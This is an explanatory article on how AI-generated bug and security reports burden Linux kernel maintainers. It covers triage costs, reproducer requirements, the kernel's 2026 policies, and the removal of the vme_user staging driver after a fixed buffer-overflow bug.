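# AI-generated bug reports and the time of Linux kernel developers

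## How bugs in Linux are reported, checked and fixed

On 1 December 2026, the blogger Scott Donaldson argued in *AI Slop Is Wasting Open Source Developers' Time* that AI-generated bug reports waste Linux kernel developers' time and that open source projects should close unverified ones.

Linux is an open source operating system, so anyone may read its source code, change it and pass it on. The kernel is its core, the program that sits between the hardware and the applications and gives each application its share of memory, disk and network. In his slides *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, counts 5,221 contributors from more than 375 employers in 2025. They made 78,209 changes that year, or nearly nine an hour. No support department screens bug reports for these developers. Anyone who finds a bug emails the people who maintain the code, and they have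 to read the email themselves.

### From report to release

The Linux kernel is divided into subsystems, such as networking and memory management. These include drivers, each of which operates one kind of device. Most parts have a maintainer, a developer who is responsible for the part and decides which changes to accept. A user whose machine crashes each time she unplugs a network adapter can find the right maintainers in a file that comes with the source code. She sends her report to them and to a public mailing list, where any developer can read and answer it.

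The next step is triage, which means deciding whether a report is true, new and serious, and who should handle it. The maintainer will want the exact kernel version, since the bug may already be gone from the current code. They will also want a reproducer, which is code or a set of steps that triggers the bug, so that others can confirm it. In this example, unplugging the adapter would be enough, and doing it again after the fix shows whether the fix works.

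To fix the bug, someone writes a patch, which is a proposed change to the code, and posts it to the mailing list. The author may be the reporter, the maintainer or someone else. Other developers comment, and the author revises the patch and posts it again. This can be quick for a small fix or take years for a large and disputed change. Once the maintainer accepts the patch, they add it to their own copy of the kernel source.

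Linus Torvalds, who began Linux in 1991, then "pulls" the collected changes from the top-level maintainers into the mainline, the official version of the kernel. Only he can do this, but he cannot read everything he pulls. In an old count from the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, Torvalds himself chose 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in version 2.6.38. The rest reached him through what developers call a chain of trust, in which each maintainer relies on the ones further down. Most of the checking therefore happens near the bottom of the chain, among maintainers who mostly have day jobs as well, according to the same guide.

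A new version of Linux appears every eight or nine weeks. Torvalds accepts new features for about two weeks, then publishes the first release candidate, marked -rc1. He publishes another roughly every week, and during this time developers should send him only fixes. The final release usually follows between -rc6 and -rc9. Linux 7.4-rc5, from the end of November 2026, was a test version published a few weeks before the final Linux 7.4 was expected. A fix for the network adapter could be added at any of these stages.

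Most people run an older kernel than that. Kroah-Hartman maintains the stable releases, which bring fixes to versions already in use. A patch qualifies if it fixes a significant bug and Torvalds has already merged it into the mainline. The stable releases received about 50 such changes a day in 2025. Distributors such as Fedora and Ubuntu then package the result for their users. Kroah-Hartman also maintains the staging directory, which holds drivers that fall short of the kernel's usual standard. Developers eventually remove a staging driver if nobody improves it. According to the announcement of his 2026 keynote, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, he is also responsible for USB, several other areas, and old code that he "wishes he could forget about" but that AI-generated reports keep bringing up.

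Andrew Morton has looked after memory management, the code that hands out and reclaims a machine's working memory, since before developers regarded it as a separate subsystem. In May 2026, as LWN's *Leading items* (2026) reported, he described the layers of protection that keep bad patches from reaching the public. A change spends weeks in his test version and further weeks in the mainline, and fixes can follow in the stable kernels for years. He also counted Sashiko, an automated AI service that reviews patches posted to kernel mailing lists, as a layer. Morton had announced in April that he would begin to step back, but *Merge tag 'mm-stable-2026-08-18-18-39'* (2026), a log entry, shows that he was still sending Torvalds changes in August.

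### Why a security report takes a different route

Some bugs, called vulnerabilities, let a person do something on a machine that they have no right to do. A public report of a vulnerability can serve as instructions for an attack until the fix is out. The kernel therefore has a security list, a private email address at which a small team receives reports of urgent vulnerabilities. Kroah-Hartman has belonged to the team since its creation in 2005. Willy Tarreau, another member, has written much of its recent guidance. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* describes him as the creator of HAProxy, a program that spreads web traffic over several servers, and a longtime maintainer of stable kernels.

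According to *Security bugs* in the Linux kernel documentation, reporters should write to the maintainers of the affected code and copy in the kernel security team, which helps to confirm and fix the bug. Reporters often left out the maintainers. In April, Tarreau (2026) proposed clearer instructions in *Documentation*, hoping that the team would no longer have to look up the maintainers for 90% of reports.

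For a vulnerability that is still secret, the team may agree to an embargo, a period in which those involved keep it quiet while they prepare a fix. Once a sound fix exists, the team will hold it back for at most seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases, and only to let others test it and organise a large rollout. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that bugs found with AI are now handled more publicly.

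The last step is assigning a CVE, a public identifier for one known vulnerability, which companies use to track what they need to patch. A separate group of kernel developers assigns CVEs, normally after the fix has reached a stable kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* explains that the group assigns them liberally because the kernel sits so deep in a system that almost any bug in it might be exploitable, and often nobody can tell at the time of the fix. In 2025 the group assigned about 100 a week. A kernel CVE is therefore weak evidence of danger, because a fixed bug that might affect security can get one even if nobody has demonstrated an attack.

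The same uncertainty makes it hard for a maintainer to dismiss a report. Suppose the report describes a buffer overflow, where code writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. If a packet from the internet can trigger the overflow, a stranger may be able to take over the machine. If only the administrator can trigger it, an attacker gains nothing, because the administrator already controls the machine. The faulty line may look the same in both cases. Someone has to work out which code paths reach it, what permissions each path requires, and what an attacker could do with the overwritten memory.

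Tarreau put the kernel's answers to such questions in writing in a May 2026 patch, also headed *Documentation*. It contains the kernel's threat model, a statement of which attackers and situations the project defends against, and so of which bugs count as vulnerabilities. An ordinary user must not be able to read another user's private data or crash the system. A long list of other problems falls outside the model, though developers should still fix them as ordinary bugs:

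- anything that the administrator does with the administrator's own powers
- faults in staging drivers
- most crashes that follow from mounting a deliberately corrupted disk image
- attacks that need a fake USB device
- failures of an extra layer of protection, where the attacker must already have broken through another one

Sorting the reports takes knowledge, even with the list at hand. For example, only administrators normally have the right to configure the network, but many kernels let ordinary users create a "user namespace", a closed-off environment in which they have such rights, within limits. Whether a bug that requires this right matters then depends on whether its effects stay inside the namespace. According to the kernel's own guide, the team "would rather triage a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability".

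### Fuzzers, static analysers and language models

Programs have searched the kernel for bugs for many years. One method is fuzzing, which *Fuzzing the Linux Kernel* (Konovalov, 2022) defines as feeding a program random inputs until it crashes. The main kernel fuzzer, syzkaller, tracks which parts of the code each input reaches and uses this to aim for parts it has not yet tried. Google runs it around the clock and mails the results to developers. In *Syzbot BoF*, Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues (2025) count more than 13,500 bugs reported this way since 2017.

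Static analysis tools check source code without running it. They apply fixed rules, such as that a function which takes a lock must release it on every path out, and print a warning where a rule seems to be broken. Some warnings are wrong because the tool cannot always rule out paths that never occur in practice.

Searching for bugs with a language model takes very little preparation. Kroah-Hartman's slides for *LLMs and the kernel security process* show a single command that tells the model it is playing in a hacking contest and should write up the most serious vulnerability it can find. Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, used a short script to run the company's coding tool on every source file of the kernel. By April 2026, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026), this had identified five vulnerabilities, including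 one in file-sharing code from 2003. A human still had to check hundreds of possible crashes.

After such a prompt, the model's work looks much like a human researcher's. In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described a search through GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. The model first tried fuzzing and then read through the code, both without success. It then searched the record of past changes and found one that had fixed a security hole. It looked for other places that called the same function, found one without the new protection, and built a file that crashed the program there.

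Another of their cases is a bug that random inputs tend to miss. CGIF, a library for GIF images, relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original. It nearly always is, but the compression method uses a fixed-size table and adds an extra marker when the table fills up. The model worked out how to fill the table and make the output larger than the memory reserved for it. A fuzzer could run every line of CGIF without producing the sequence that causes this overflow.

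For maintainers, the methods differ most in the reports they produce. A fuzzer's report starts from a crash that has happened, so the maintainer knows the crash is real, though it may be trivial. A model can also produce a crash, as one did for GhostScript, but only if its user asks for one, and the user still has to confirm that it works. Users can skip both steps. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes a real kernel flaw that a model found just by reading code, without any tools. Heelan had been auditing that code himself and could judge the answer. Someone without that knowledge gets the same kind of text, with function names, a chain of events and a severity rating, whether the model is right or wrong. If they report the bug without checking it, the maintainer has to check it instead. Kroah-Hartman's slides put the error rate of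 the best models at a quarter. Carlini and colleagues limited themselves to bugs that corrupt memory, partly because a crash can confirm them, and checked every one before reporting it.

### Four burdens

People often use "AI slop" for all AI-assisted reports, whether a language model found the bug, wrote the text, or did both. The term fits AI output that someone submits without checking and that has little or no value. Much of what takes up maintainers' time is different, so it helps to distinguish four burdens.

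A false positive is a reported bug that does not exist or cannot occur. Typically the model has missed a check elsewhere in the code that prevents the bug, and the maintainer must find that check to be sure the report is wrong. In 2025 Kroah-Hartman estimated that the security team received about one AI-hallucinated report a week (LWN, *Quote of the week*). Reporters would catch most false positives if they tried to trigger the bug before reporting it.

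Duplicates, reports of a bug that someone else has already reported, are harder to prevent. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted in April, Tarreau wrote that the team was now receiving reports of the same bug from two different people every day, and that this had never happened before. Testing does not prevent duplicates, because both reporters may have done careful work and neither can see the other's email on a private list.

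Other reports describe real but minor bugs, which lie outside the threat model or in code that hardly anyone runs. According to the kernel's guide, most reports to the security team are about ordinary bugs that the sender mistook for vulnerabilities. These reports are less clearly a waste of time, since fixing the bugs improves the kernel. But because senders present them as urgent, maintainers interrupt other work to check bugs that could have waited.

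The last burden is poor patches. Kroah-Hartman complains of models that pad a patch with long explanations and needless comments, which a reviewer has to read before judging the change. A patch may also hide a symptom without fixing the cause. The security team asks reporters to send a tested fix with the bug report, which saves the maintainer from writing one, but someone still has to review it. Morton said in May that a few people do most of the reviewing in memory management.

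## The case for turning away unverified AI reports

Donaldson's article is an opinion column, and he says the "views and prejudices" in it are his own. He wrote it after Kroah-Hartman had asked Torvalds to remove a driver that apparently nobody used but that people kept scanning with language models. He starts from the claim that AI makes people more productive. If someone spends thirty seconds generating a security report and a developer then spends two hours investigating and dismissing it, the sender looks busy, but only by using up the developer's time.

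A conscientious developer has to take a claimed vulnerability seriously, and by the time they have checked it, the sender may have moved on to another project. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how open source projects govern AI contributions, describes fabricated security reports as especially burdensome because they arrive in high-priority channels and immediately use up scarce time. Maintainers can also no longer treat good writing as a fair sign of careful analysis, according to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026).

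Donaldson therefore wants projects to close unverified AI-generated security reports and block people who keep sending them. He doesn't think a volunteer should have to spend an evening explaining to the sender why the chatbot is wrong. Seth Larson, who triages security reports for open source projects, had gone further in ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad*, saying that maintainers should treat low-quality AI reports as if they were malicious.

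The proposal is narrower than the article's title, *AI Slop Is Wasting Open Source Developers' Time*, might suggest. Donaldson objects to people who send a model's output without verifying it, explaining the problem or helping to test a fix. He has no objection to AI finding genuine bugs, and he considers the contribution worthwhile when someone does all three.

He expects critics to say that a strict policy will discourage new contributors. He replies that an inexperienced user who reports a reproducible crash is nothing like someone who churns out speculative reports about code they don't understand. He would rather receive three badly worded sentences from someone who uses the program than three polished pages from someone who has never installed it.

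That is a reasonable view of who deserves patience, but whether someone found a bug through actual use is a poor guide to whether the report is right. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 120,918 public bug reports from 101 projects, including the Linux kernel. Among the reports maintainers had ruled on, 79% of those found by reading source code were valid, compared with 45% of those found in ordinary use. Users can easily mistake intended behaviour for a bug. His point about a reproducible crash is stronger, since reports without reproduction steps were less likely to be valid.

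His last argument is that volunteers who maintain small programs in their spare time may have to spend it on dubious security reports instead of writing features. He fears that if this happens often enough, good programmers will find a more enjoyable hobby. He accepts that the kernel is less exposed because companies pay for much of the work on it. He names nobody who has quit over AI reports. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the reports were mainly going to the most popular projects, which have more people to deal with them, though maintainers of smaller projects feared they would be next.

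### Is two hours realistic?

Donaldson offers the two hours as a hypothetical and cites no measurement. People who handle such reports have given rough figures of a similar size. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, also gave Axios a hypothetical figure, "two to eight hours" of a maintainer's unbudgeted time. He estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and that some now get hundreds at once.

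Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. He wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four members of the project's security team, perhaps for half an hour and sometimes for up to three hours each, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. Some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could take up all that time.

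More accurate reports can take maintainers more time. In slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) puts the time at "hours to days per issue" and notes that higher-quality reports take longer. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a nonexistent function after one search, but must work through the code to assess a plausible report about a real one.

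Many other reports take almost no time because nobody answers them. In Liu and colleagues' data, fewer than a fifth of the reports of AI-discovered bugs got a reply from a maintainer within 30 days. Of the 160 such reports that projects closed within 90 days, 71 had no comments. Those were public bug reports, and a privately reported vulnerability is harder to ignore. Two hours is therefore a fair guess for a security report that maintainers take seriously, but too high as an average for all AI-assisted reports.

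### What each real bug costs

At thirty seconds to produce a report and two hours to check it, checking takes 240 times as long. A person who kept up that pace for an hour would produce 120 reports, and checking them would take 240 hours, or six forty-hour weeks. How much of that time is wasted depends on how many of the reports are true, because two hours would be well spent learning of a dangerous bug.

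Say that checking a report takes t hours on average and that a share p of the reports is true. Maintainers then have to check 1/p reports for each real bug, which takes t/p hours. With t = 2:

- if one report in twenty is true, each real bug costs 40 hours
- if two thirds are true, it costs 3 hours
- if three quarters are true, it costs about 2.7 hours

False reports take up 38 of the 40 hours when one report in twenty is genuine, but only about 40 minutes of the 2.7 hours when three quarters are. About 5% of the reports that curl received in the first half of 2025 were genuine vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops*. Stenberg classed only about a fifth of all submissions as AI slop, however, so many of the bad ones showed no clear sign of AI. The higher shares match Kroah-Hartman's estimates for what current models find in the kernel. The strength of Donaldson's case depends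 far more on p, the share of reports that are genuine, than on whether a report takes one hour or three.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) uses a fuller version of the same model, adding the cost of running the AI, judging how serious a bug is, and preparing and shipping the fix. It applies the model to a search of Firefox's code in which Anthropic submitted 112 reports and Mozilla, the browser's maker, accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. That is about five reports for each vulnerability, or ten hours of checking at two hours a report. The paper itself assumes half an hour to two hours per report and an expert's wage of $100 to $250 an hour, so checking costs $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. The range is wide because nobody has published the actual hours.

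The value of p also depends on which reports count as true. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes how an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in November 2026. The project confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs. At two hours per report, that would be 18 hours per vulnerability but only 2.2 hours per genuine problem. A maintainer who wants to improve the code would be pleased with 2.2 hours, but one who has to treat all 45 reports as urgent would care more about the 18.

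Duplicates take up maintainers' time even when every report is accurate. If k people on average report each real bug, and maintainers check every report from scratch, each real bug takes k × t/p hours. With two reporters per bug and three quarters of the reports true, that is 5.3 hours instead of 2.7. If maintainers can recognise each repeat in ten minutes, the time falls to 3.5 hours. Recognising a repeat may take longer when two reports describe the same fault in different words or attribute it to different functions.

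A verification rule would not prevent these repeats, but it would help with reports of bugs that developers have already fixed. According to the Linux kernel documentation, such reports are common, and a reporter can avoid sending one by checking the current code.

### Asking for a reproducer

Donaldson does not define "verified". The most practical test is a working reproducer, because a maintainer can run it without trusting the sender. Requiring one moves part of the work to the sender. If building and testing it takes an hour, the ratio of the sender's time to the maintainer's goes from 1:240 to about 1:2, and it no longer makes sense to send a hundred guesses in the hope that one is right. Pesoli and colleagues also argue, on economic grounds, that an organisation that searches open source code with AI should pay to validate its findings and prepare patches before it contacts the maintainers.

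The requirement should also raise p, since most false reports will fail the test. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) describes ReproCue, a tool that builds reproducers for bugs pointed out by the AI reviewer Sashiko. Its developers sent 49 reports with reproducers to kernel maintainers, who replied to 35 and confirmed 34. Maintainers confirmed 9.3% of a sample of Sashiko's own emails. The gap overstates the effect of the reproducer, because a bug that a tool can trigger was more likely to be real in the first place. A report that gets no reply may also still be real, since maintainers confirmed only 16.4% of the emails from syzbot, which reports the crashes that syzkaller finds.

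Similarly, across the 101 projects Liu and colleagues studied, the odds that maintainers would judge a report valid were 2.25 times as high when the reporter had used AI to reproduce or test the bug, after allowing for the project, the date and other features of the report. Using AI to write the report made no clear difference. Liu and colleagues also submitted 53 reports on bugs that AI had found by fuzzing, after rerunning every reproducer on the latest version. Maintainers accepted 37 and rejected two, and the rest had no clear verdict yet.

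However, somebody has to run the reproducer. Maintainers in the same study rejected 8 of 34 openly AI-generated reproducers, or 24%, against 5% of the others. The sample is small, but Stenberg's slides also include a report with an invented debugging session and a crash that never happened. A reproducer also doesn't show that a bug is serious. All 45 findings that the scanning service sent to curl came with one.

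The larger drawback is that some real bugs are hard to reproduce. A race condition, for instance, occurs only when two operations overlap in a particular way, and a program may run thousands of times before they do. *ARVO* (2024), a project that rebuilds old vulnerabilities so that others can study them, tried its method on 100 kernel bugs that syzbot had reported, each with a reproducer. It triggered 78. Another 20 did not cause a crash in the time allowed, typically because they were race conditions, and two failed to build. Other bugs can be reproduced only on hardware that the reporter does not own.

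Suppose a rule requiring a reproducer lets through 80% of true reports, roughly the ARVO figure, and 5% of false ones, which is a guess. Suppose also that checking each report still takes two hours and that 100 people have something to report.

| | One in twenty reports true | Three quarters true |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of checking without the rule | 200 | 200 |
| Hours of checking with the rule | about 18 | about 123 |
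| Real bugs reported without the rule | 5 | 75 |
| Real bugs reported with the rule | 4 | 60 |
| Hours saved for each real bug lost | about 180 | about 5 |

When nearly all reports are false, the rule is well worth having. When most are true, the project loses a real bug for every five hours it saves, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the lost bugs are. Duplicates reduce the loss a little, because a second finder may manage to build a reproducer when the first could not, though neither is likely to succeed with a race condition. A project can also make exceptions. The Linux kernel documentation treats a missing reproducer as a reason for serious doubt, but its instructions for AI assistants call for "the reproducer or its status", which would allow a reporter to explain why there isn't one.

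### From open door to outright ban

The poll in Donaldson's article asks readers how open source projects should deal with AI-generated bug reports. It offers six answers:

- accept them without restrictions
- accept them only if someone has independently verified the findings
- accept them only with a tested fix
- reject all of them
- leave the decision to individual maintainers
- undecided

His own proposal is closest to requiring verification, although he would let the reporter do it. Accepting every report loses no bugs but leaves maintainers to do all the checking, which is tolerable only if p is high or few reports arrive.

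Asking for a tested fix as well makes the sender do even more of the work, and excludes people who can demonstrate a bug but don't know the code well enough to fix it. It may also help maintainers less than expected, since Liu and colleagues found that maintainers rejected about a third of the proposed fixes even when the reported bugs turned out to be real.

A complete ban discards true reports along with false ones, and Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that AI reports are now too accurate for that. A ban is also hard to enforce. As early as 2025, *Death by a thousand slops* described reports that the curl team suspected were AI-generated but could not immediately identify as such. A ban also gives honest reporters a reason to hide how they found a bug, which maintainers would want to know when looking for duplicates.

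Blocking individuals, the other half of Donaldson's proposal, has a similar weakness. Stenberg called it a "rather toothless threat" on HackerOne, which curl then used to receive reports, because a new user could open another account the next week. Blocking would still stop someone who keeps writing under the same name. But most of the time saved has to come from closing reports, and that works only if a maintainer can quickly see whether the sender has done the checking.

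If maintainers chose for themselves, each could weigh these drawbacks for their own code. A maintainer of networking code, where a missed bug might let an attacker take over a machine, could accept reports without a reproducer, while the maintainer of an old driver with very few users could insist on a tested fix. But reporters would have to learn a different rule for each part of the project.

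## The vme_user driver: code removed after AI reports

Kroah-Hartman deleted vme_user, the driver that prompted Donaldson's article, an option the poll doesn't include. Emails from the months before the deletion show what some of the reports and patches were like.

### An old bus and its driver

VMEbus, which dates from 1981, is a set of shared connections (a bus) through which the circuit boards in a computer exchange data. Gerke, in *Zu hoher Wartungsaufwand* (2026), describes the deleted code as a driver for industrial and military hardware. A modern computer reaches VME boards through a bridge, a chip that translates between VMEbus and PCI, the usual connection for expansion cards. The vme_user driver let programs read and write over the bus directly, so a factory's control program, for example, could fetch measurements from a board without a separate kernel driver for that board.

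The driver joined the kernel in 2009, in the staging directory, which holds unfinished drivers. Kroah-Hartman (2009) warned in *The Linux Staging tree, what it is and is not* that the directory was not a place to "dump code and run away". When someone loads a staging driver, the kernel logs a warning that the driver's quality is unknown and sets a flag that appears in later crash reports. Most kernel developers will not look into crashes with this flag.

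Nobody brought vme_user up to standard. Bergmann (2022) wrote in a log message that maintenance of the VME code had effectively stopped in 2017 and all later changes were clean-ups applied across the whole kernel. He had just removed one of the two bridge drivers and support for the only remaining board. In April 2022, a developer sent patches to tidy the driver's directory, and Kroah-Hartman asked, "What about deleting the vme drivers entirely?" The developer offered to write the removal patch, but Kroah-Hartman preferred to wait.

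Deleting neglected staging drivers was already routine. In 2014, Torvalds recorded in the log for Linux 3.17 that 14 of them had been removed because they were obsolete and nobody was willing to clean them up. By that standard, vme_user was ready for removal years before anyone examined it with a language model.

### A window larger than its buffer

In May 2026 Rion Kiguchi reported a memory bug in vme_user to the kernel's private security list. Kroah-Hartman and Tarreau advised handling it in public, and on 9 May Kiguchi (2026) posted a description and a patch to the mailing list.

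The bug concerns "slave windows", stretches of the computer's own memory that other boards on the bus can read and write. For each window, the driver sets aside a 128 KiB buffer. A program chooses the window's size, and the driver passed that number to the bridge without comparing it with the buffer's size. When the program later read or wrote through the window, the driver checked the request only against the window's size.

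If a program sets a window of 256 KiB and asks for byte 200,000, the request passes the check, although the 128 KiB buffer ended almost 69,000 bytes earlier. The program then reads or overwrites whatever the kernel keeps there. The driver accepted windows of up to 4 GiB. Alhouseen (2026), who sent a patch for the same bug in June, added that an oversized window exposes the neighbouring memory to the other boards on the bus.

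A later version of Kiguchi's patch also covered a related problem with windows of size zero. The driver checked the requested position against the window's size minus one. It stored the size as an unsigned integer, which cannot be negative, so zero minus one wrapped around to the largest value the type can hold, and every position passed the check.

Kiguchi ran three reproducers on a test version of Linux 7.1 with KASAN, a debugging tool that reports when kernel code touches memory outside the area set aside for it. With the patch applied, all three failed with an error message, and KASAN reported nothing.

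Kroah-Hartman told Kiguchi to document the AI tool "used to find and fix this", as the kernel's rules then required, and the next versions name Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, in a tag. The tag does not show whether the model found the bug, wrote the patch, or both. In October, Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that kernel developers had since dropped the requirement for such tags.

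Tautschnig (2026), an Amazon developer, found the bug with two conventional analysis tools rather than AI. One traces where user-supplied values end up in the code, and the other explores possible paths through the code up to a set limit. Tautschnig then confirmed the bug without real hardware by using vme_fake, a software-only bridge. Writing 256 KiB into the 128 KiB buffer caused KASAN to report an overflow.

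### Four people, one bug

Kiguchi posted the first three versions of the patch within two and a half hours. Kroah-Hartman asked Kiguchi to slow down, wait a few days between versions and check that the fix was correct, which he doubted. He also saw no need to copy in the security team, because "it is not a real security problem". After the fourth version, he referred Kiguchi to comments that Sashiko, an AI reviewer, had made on the AI-assisted patch.

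On 27 May Mendes sent another patch for the same flaws. Dan Carpenter, an experienced kernel developer, reviewed it line by line. He asked Mendes to split it up, and he rejected one change because it would alter a result that existing programs might rely on. He had also looked at the driver's check of the window's size, which seemed fine to him. Kroah-Hartman asked how Mendes had found and tested the issue.

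Alhouseen posted their patch on 25 June, a week after the second version of Tautschnig's. This time Carpenter concluded that the driver did accept any size. He first thought the flaws affected only the software bridge, which would have made them harmless in practice, but then traced them into the code for a real bridge chip too. He also noticed that the driver did not check the window's address, which he thought might allow access to any memory. Alhouseen replied that they had no VME hardware and had run only formatting checks, and withdrew the patch.

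In under seven weeks, four people sent at least eight versions of a fix for one bug in a driver that nobody was maintaining. Only Kiguchi's patches name an AI tool, so it would be wrong to blame AI for all of this work. Carpenter, who knew the code well, read the size check, accepted it, and found a month later that it did not work, which also shows why such reports take a lot of time to dismiss.

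Kernel maintainers accepted Tautschnig's fix, which cuts a transfer short at the end of the buffer. Kiguchi's first version had a similar check in the same two functions, but Kiguchi removed it as redundant, citing Kroah-Hartman's feedback.

Donaldson's rule would have saved developers little work here, because Kiguchi's report came with reproducers, an explanation and a tested fix, which is everything Donaldson asks of a worthwhile contribution. The work came from duplicates and flawed patches for a real but minor bug.

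### A high score for a driver without users

On 25 July the kernel's CVE group published CVE-2026-64449 for the bug, with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 ("High"). According to the entry, the flaw had been in the driver since 2009, and developers fixed it in Linux 7.2 and in five older series that still receive updates.

The severity score of 7.8 seems to conflict with Kroah-Hartman's remark that this was no real security problem. The difference depends on who can open the driver's device files. By default only the administrator can, and an administrator gains nothing from the bug. The score is based on the assumption that an industrial site has given an ordinary account access, described in the entry as "a reasonable deployment". If the attacker needed administrator rights, the same formula would give 6.7, or "Medium". The formula has no term for the number of people who use the driver.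 The kernel's threat model excludes faults in staging drivers.

Donaldson writes of "supposed security holes" in vme_user. The May bug was real, though "supposed" is fair if it refers to the danger. An attacker could use the bug only on a machine with a bridge, the driver loaded, and an ordinary account with access to the device files. If no such machine exists, a correct report of the bug protects nobody. We don't know whether the other reports were as accurate. Rudra (2026), in *GKH Deleted a Driver from Linux Kernel*, points out that neither the removal patch nor Kroah-Hartman's request to merge it shows what the language models had flagged.

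### Testing on the actual hardware

By the summer, staging was also receiving many AI-written clean-up patches. In July one contributor sent 61 patches for a wireless driver and admitted to using a language model for some of the work. Kroah-Hartman told the contributor to learn kernel development on their own first.

On 3 August he announced that he would reject all staging patches that come from a language model, with one exception. By then he described staging mainly as a training ground. Developers leave many easy tasks there for beginners, and having a model do them defeats that purpose. It's FOSS's *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux* (2026) quotes his warning that hiding a model's use won't help, because it is "VERY obvious".

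The exception is for genuine security fixes. Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* (2026) quotes the condition from Kroah-Hartman's email: "you must have first tested it on the actual hardware for the driver". The sender must also describe how they tested it. Kroah-Hartman conceded that language models are very good at finding suspected security issues, but estimated that at least a third of their results are "flat out wrong or harmful". He gave no data for that figure, which concerns kernel code in general, not only staging.

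An error rate of one third would hardly justify such a strict condition by itself, since most of the results would still be right. A software bridge was enough to show that the vme_user bug was real. A hardware test adds evidence that somebody still owns the device, and therefore that the bug might matter. It also guards against flaws that exist only in a simulation, which Carpenter could rule out for vme_user only by tracing the code.

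The condition effectively bans AI-found fixes for a driver whose hardware has almost disappeared. This does little harm if nobody uses the driver, but when a driver has users and the person who finds the bug isn't one of them, a correct fix has to wait for someone with the right device. Kiguchi's patch might well have failed the condition, as it mentions a kernel version and a debugging tool but no VME hardware.

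### Deleting the code

Gabriel Ramos Barbosa Mota proposed removing vme_user on 12 June, while work on the memory bug was still under way. Kroah-Hartman asked, "Are you sure there are no current users?" He also complained that Mota had not tried to compile the result. An automated test had reported a problem, and Mota (2026) sent a follow-up patch deleting a leftover reference to the driver. Another attempt three days later received an automatic reply listing common mistakes.

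A new removal patch arrived on 21 October, and Kroah-Hartman accepted it the same day. According to Rudra, the patch itself does not mention AI. Kroah-Hartman explained the removal in the pull request he sent to Torvalds on 27 November. He said that nobody uses the driver, that language models keep trying to find security bugs in it, and that deleting it means nobody has to spend more time on it. Torvalds merged the change that day and kept the explanation in the kernel's history. The change removed 8,931 lines from 16 files, and Linux 7.4-rc5 came out without them two days later.

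Kroah-Hartman had used the same reasoning in August for a driver for serial cards made by the Taiwanese company Moxa. It's FOSS's *Nobody Touched This Linux Driver for Years, Until AI Started Poking Around* (2026) reports that Moxa had stopped selling the cards in 2017 and confirmed in May 2026 that it no longer supported them. Both drivers were already candidates for deletion, and the AI reports gave Kroah-Hartman a reason to stop putting it off.

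Removing the driver saves developers time permanently, though not immediately, because nobody has to triage reports or review fixes for deleted code. The older kernel series that received the July fix still contained the driver at the time. Unless developers delete it there too, people can keep scanning it until those series are no longer supported.

The removal burdens any remaining users. A plant that relies on vme_user can stay on an older kernel until its updates end, maintain the driver itself, or ask for its return. Restoring a deleted driver is technically easy, and Kroah-Hartman said the Moxa driver could come back in a more modern form if someone needed it. But the plant may not learn of the removal until it upgrades, perhaps years later.

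The evidence that nobody uses vme_user is also weaker than it was for the Moxa driver. Moxa could answer for its own product, but many companies have built VME equipment, so no single one could answer for all of it. Nobody reported a problem while the removal was in linux-next, a public test version of the kernel, but this is weak evidence because the operators of decades-old industrial machines are unlikely to run test kernels.

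Other maintainers have removed or proposed removing larger pieces of code. Privacy Guides' *Linux Removes Support for Legacy AppleTalk Protocol in Response to AI Patches* (2026) reported in June that Linux had dropped support for AppleTalk, an old networking protocol. TechSpot describes a proposal by the developer Andrew Lunn to remove more than 27,000 lines of drivers for old network cards. He suggested a separate patch for each driver, so that anyone who still has the card and is willing to maintain the driver can easily restore it.

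A proposal to remove the kernel's amateur radio code goes further. According to LWN's *Kernel code removals driven by LLM-created security reports* (2026), the stated reason is that nobody had "stepped up to help" with the flood of AI-generated bug reports. The problem is therefore a shortage of maintainers rather than users. Anyone who still uses the code would have to get it from outside the kernel, with the same bugs and possibly fewer people to fix them.

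Kernel developers cannot delete code that many people depend on. The release candidate that dropped vme_user also contained a large set of changes to ext4, a file system that a great many Linux machines use to store their data. The ext4 maintainer, Theodore Ts'o, said that most of the bug fixes were AI-generated and that much of the new code consisted of tests for AI-generated patches. Torvalds objected to the size and timing of the changes but kept them. Removing ext4 would leave those machines unable to read their disks after an upgrade, so its developers have to check the reports and fix the bugs.

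## The kernel's security list and its 2026 rules for AI-found bugs

In the spring of 2026, the small team behind the kernel's private security list had to read many of the reports about code that developers cannot delete.

In the comment that Willison reposted, Tarreau wrote that the kernel's security team had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. The number then rose to about ten a week, an increase he attributed entirely to AI slop. Since the beginning of 2026 it had been five to ten a day, with Fridays and Tuesdays the worst. By then most of the reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to help.

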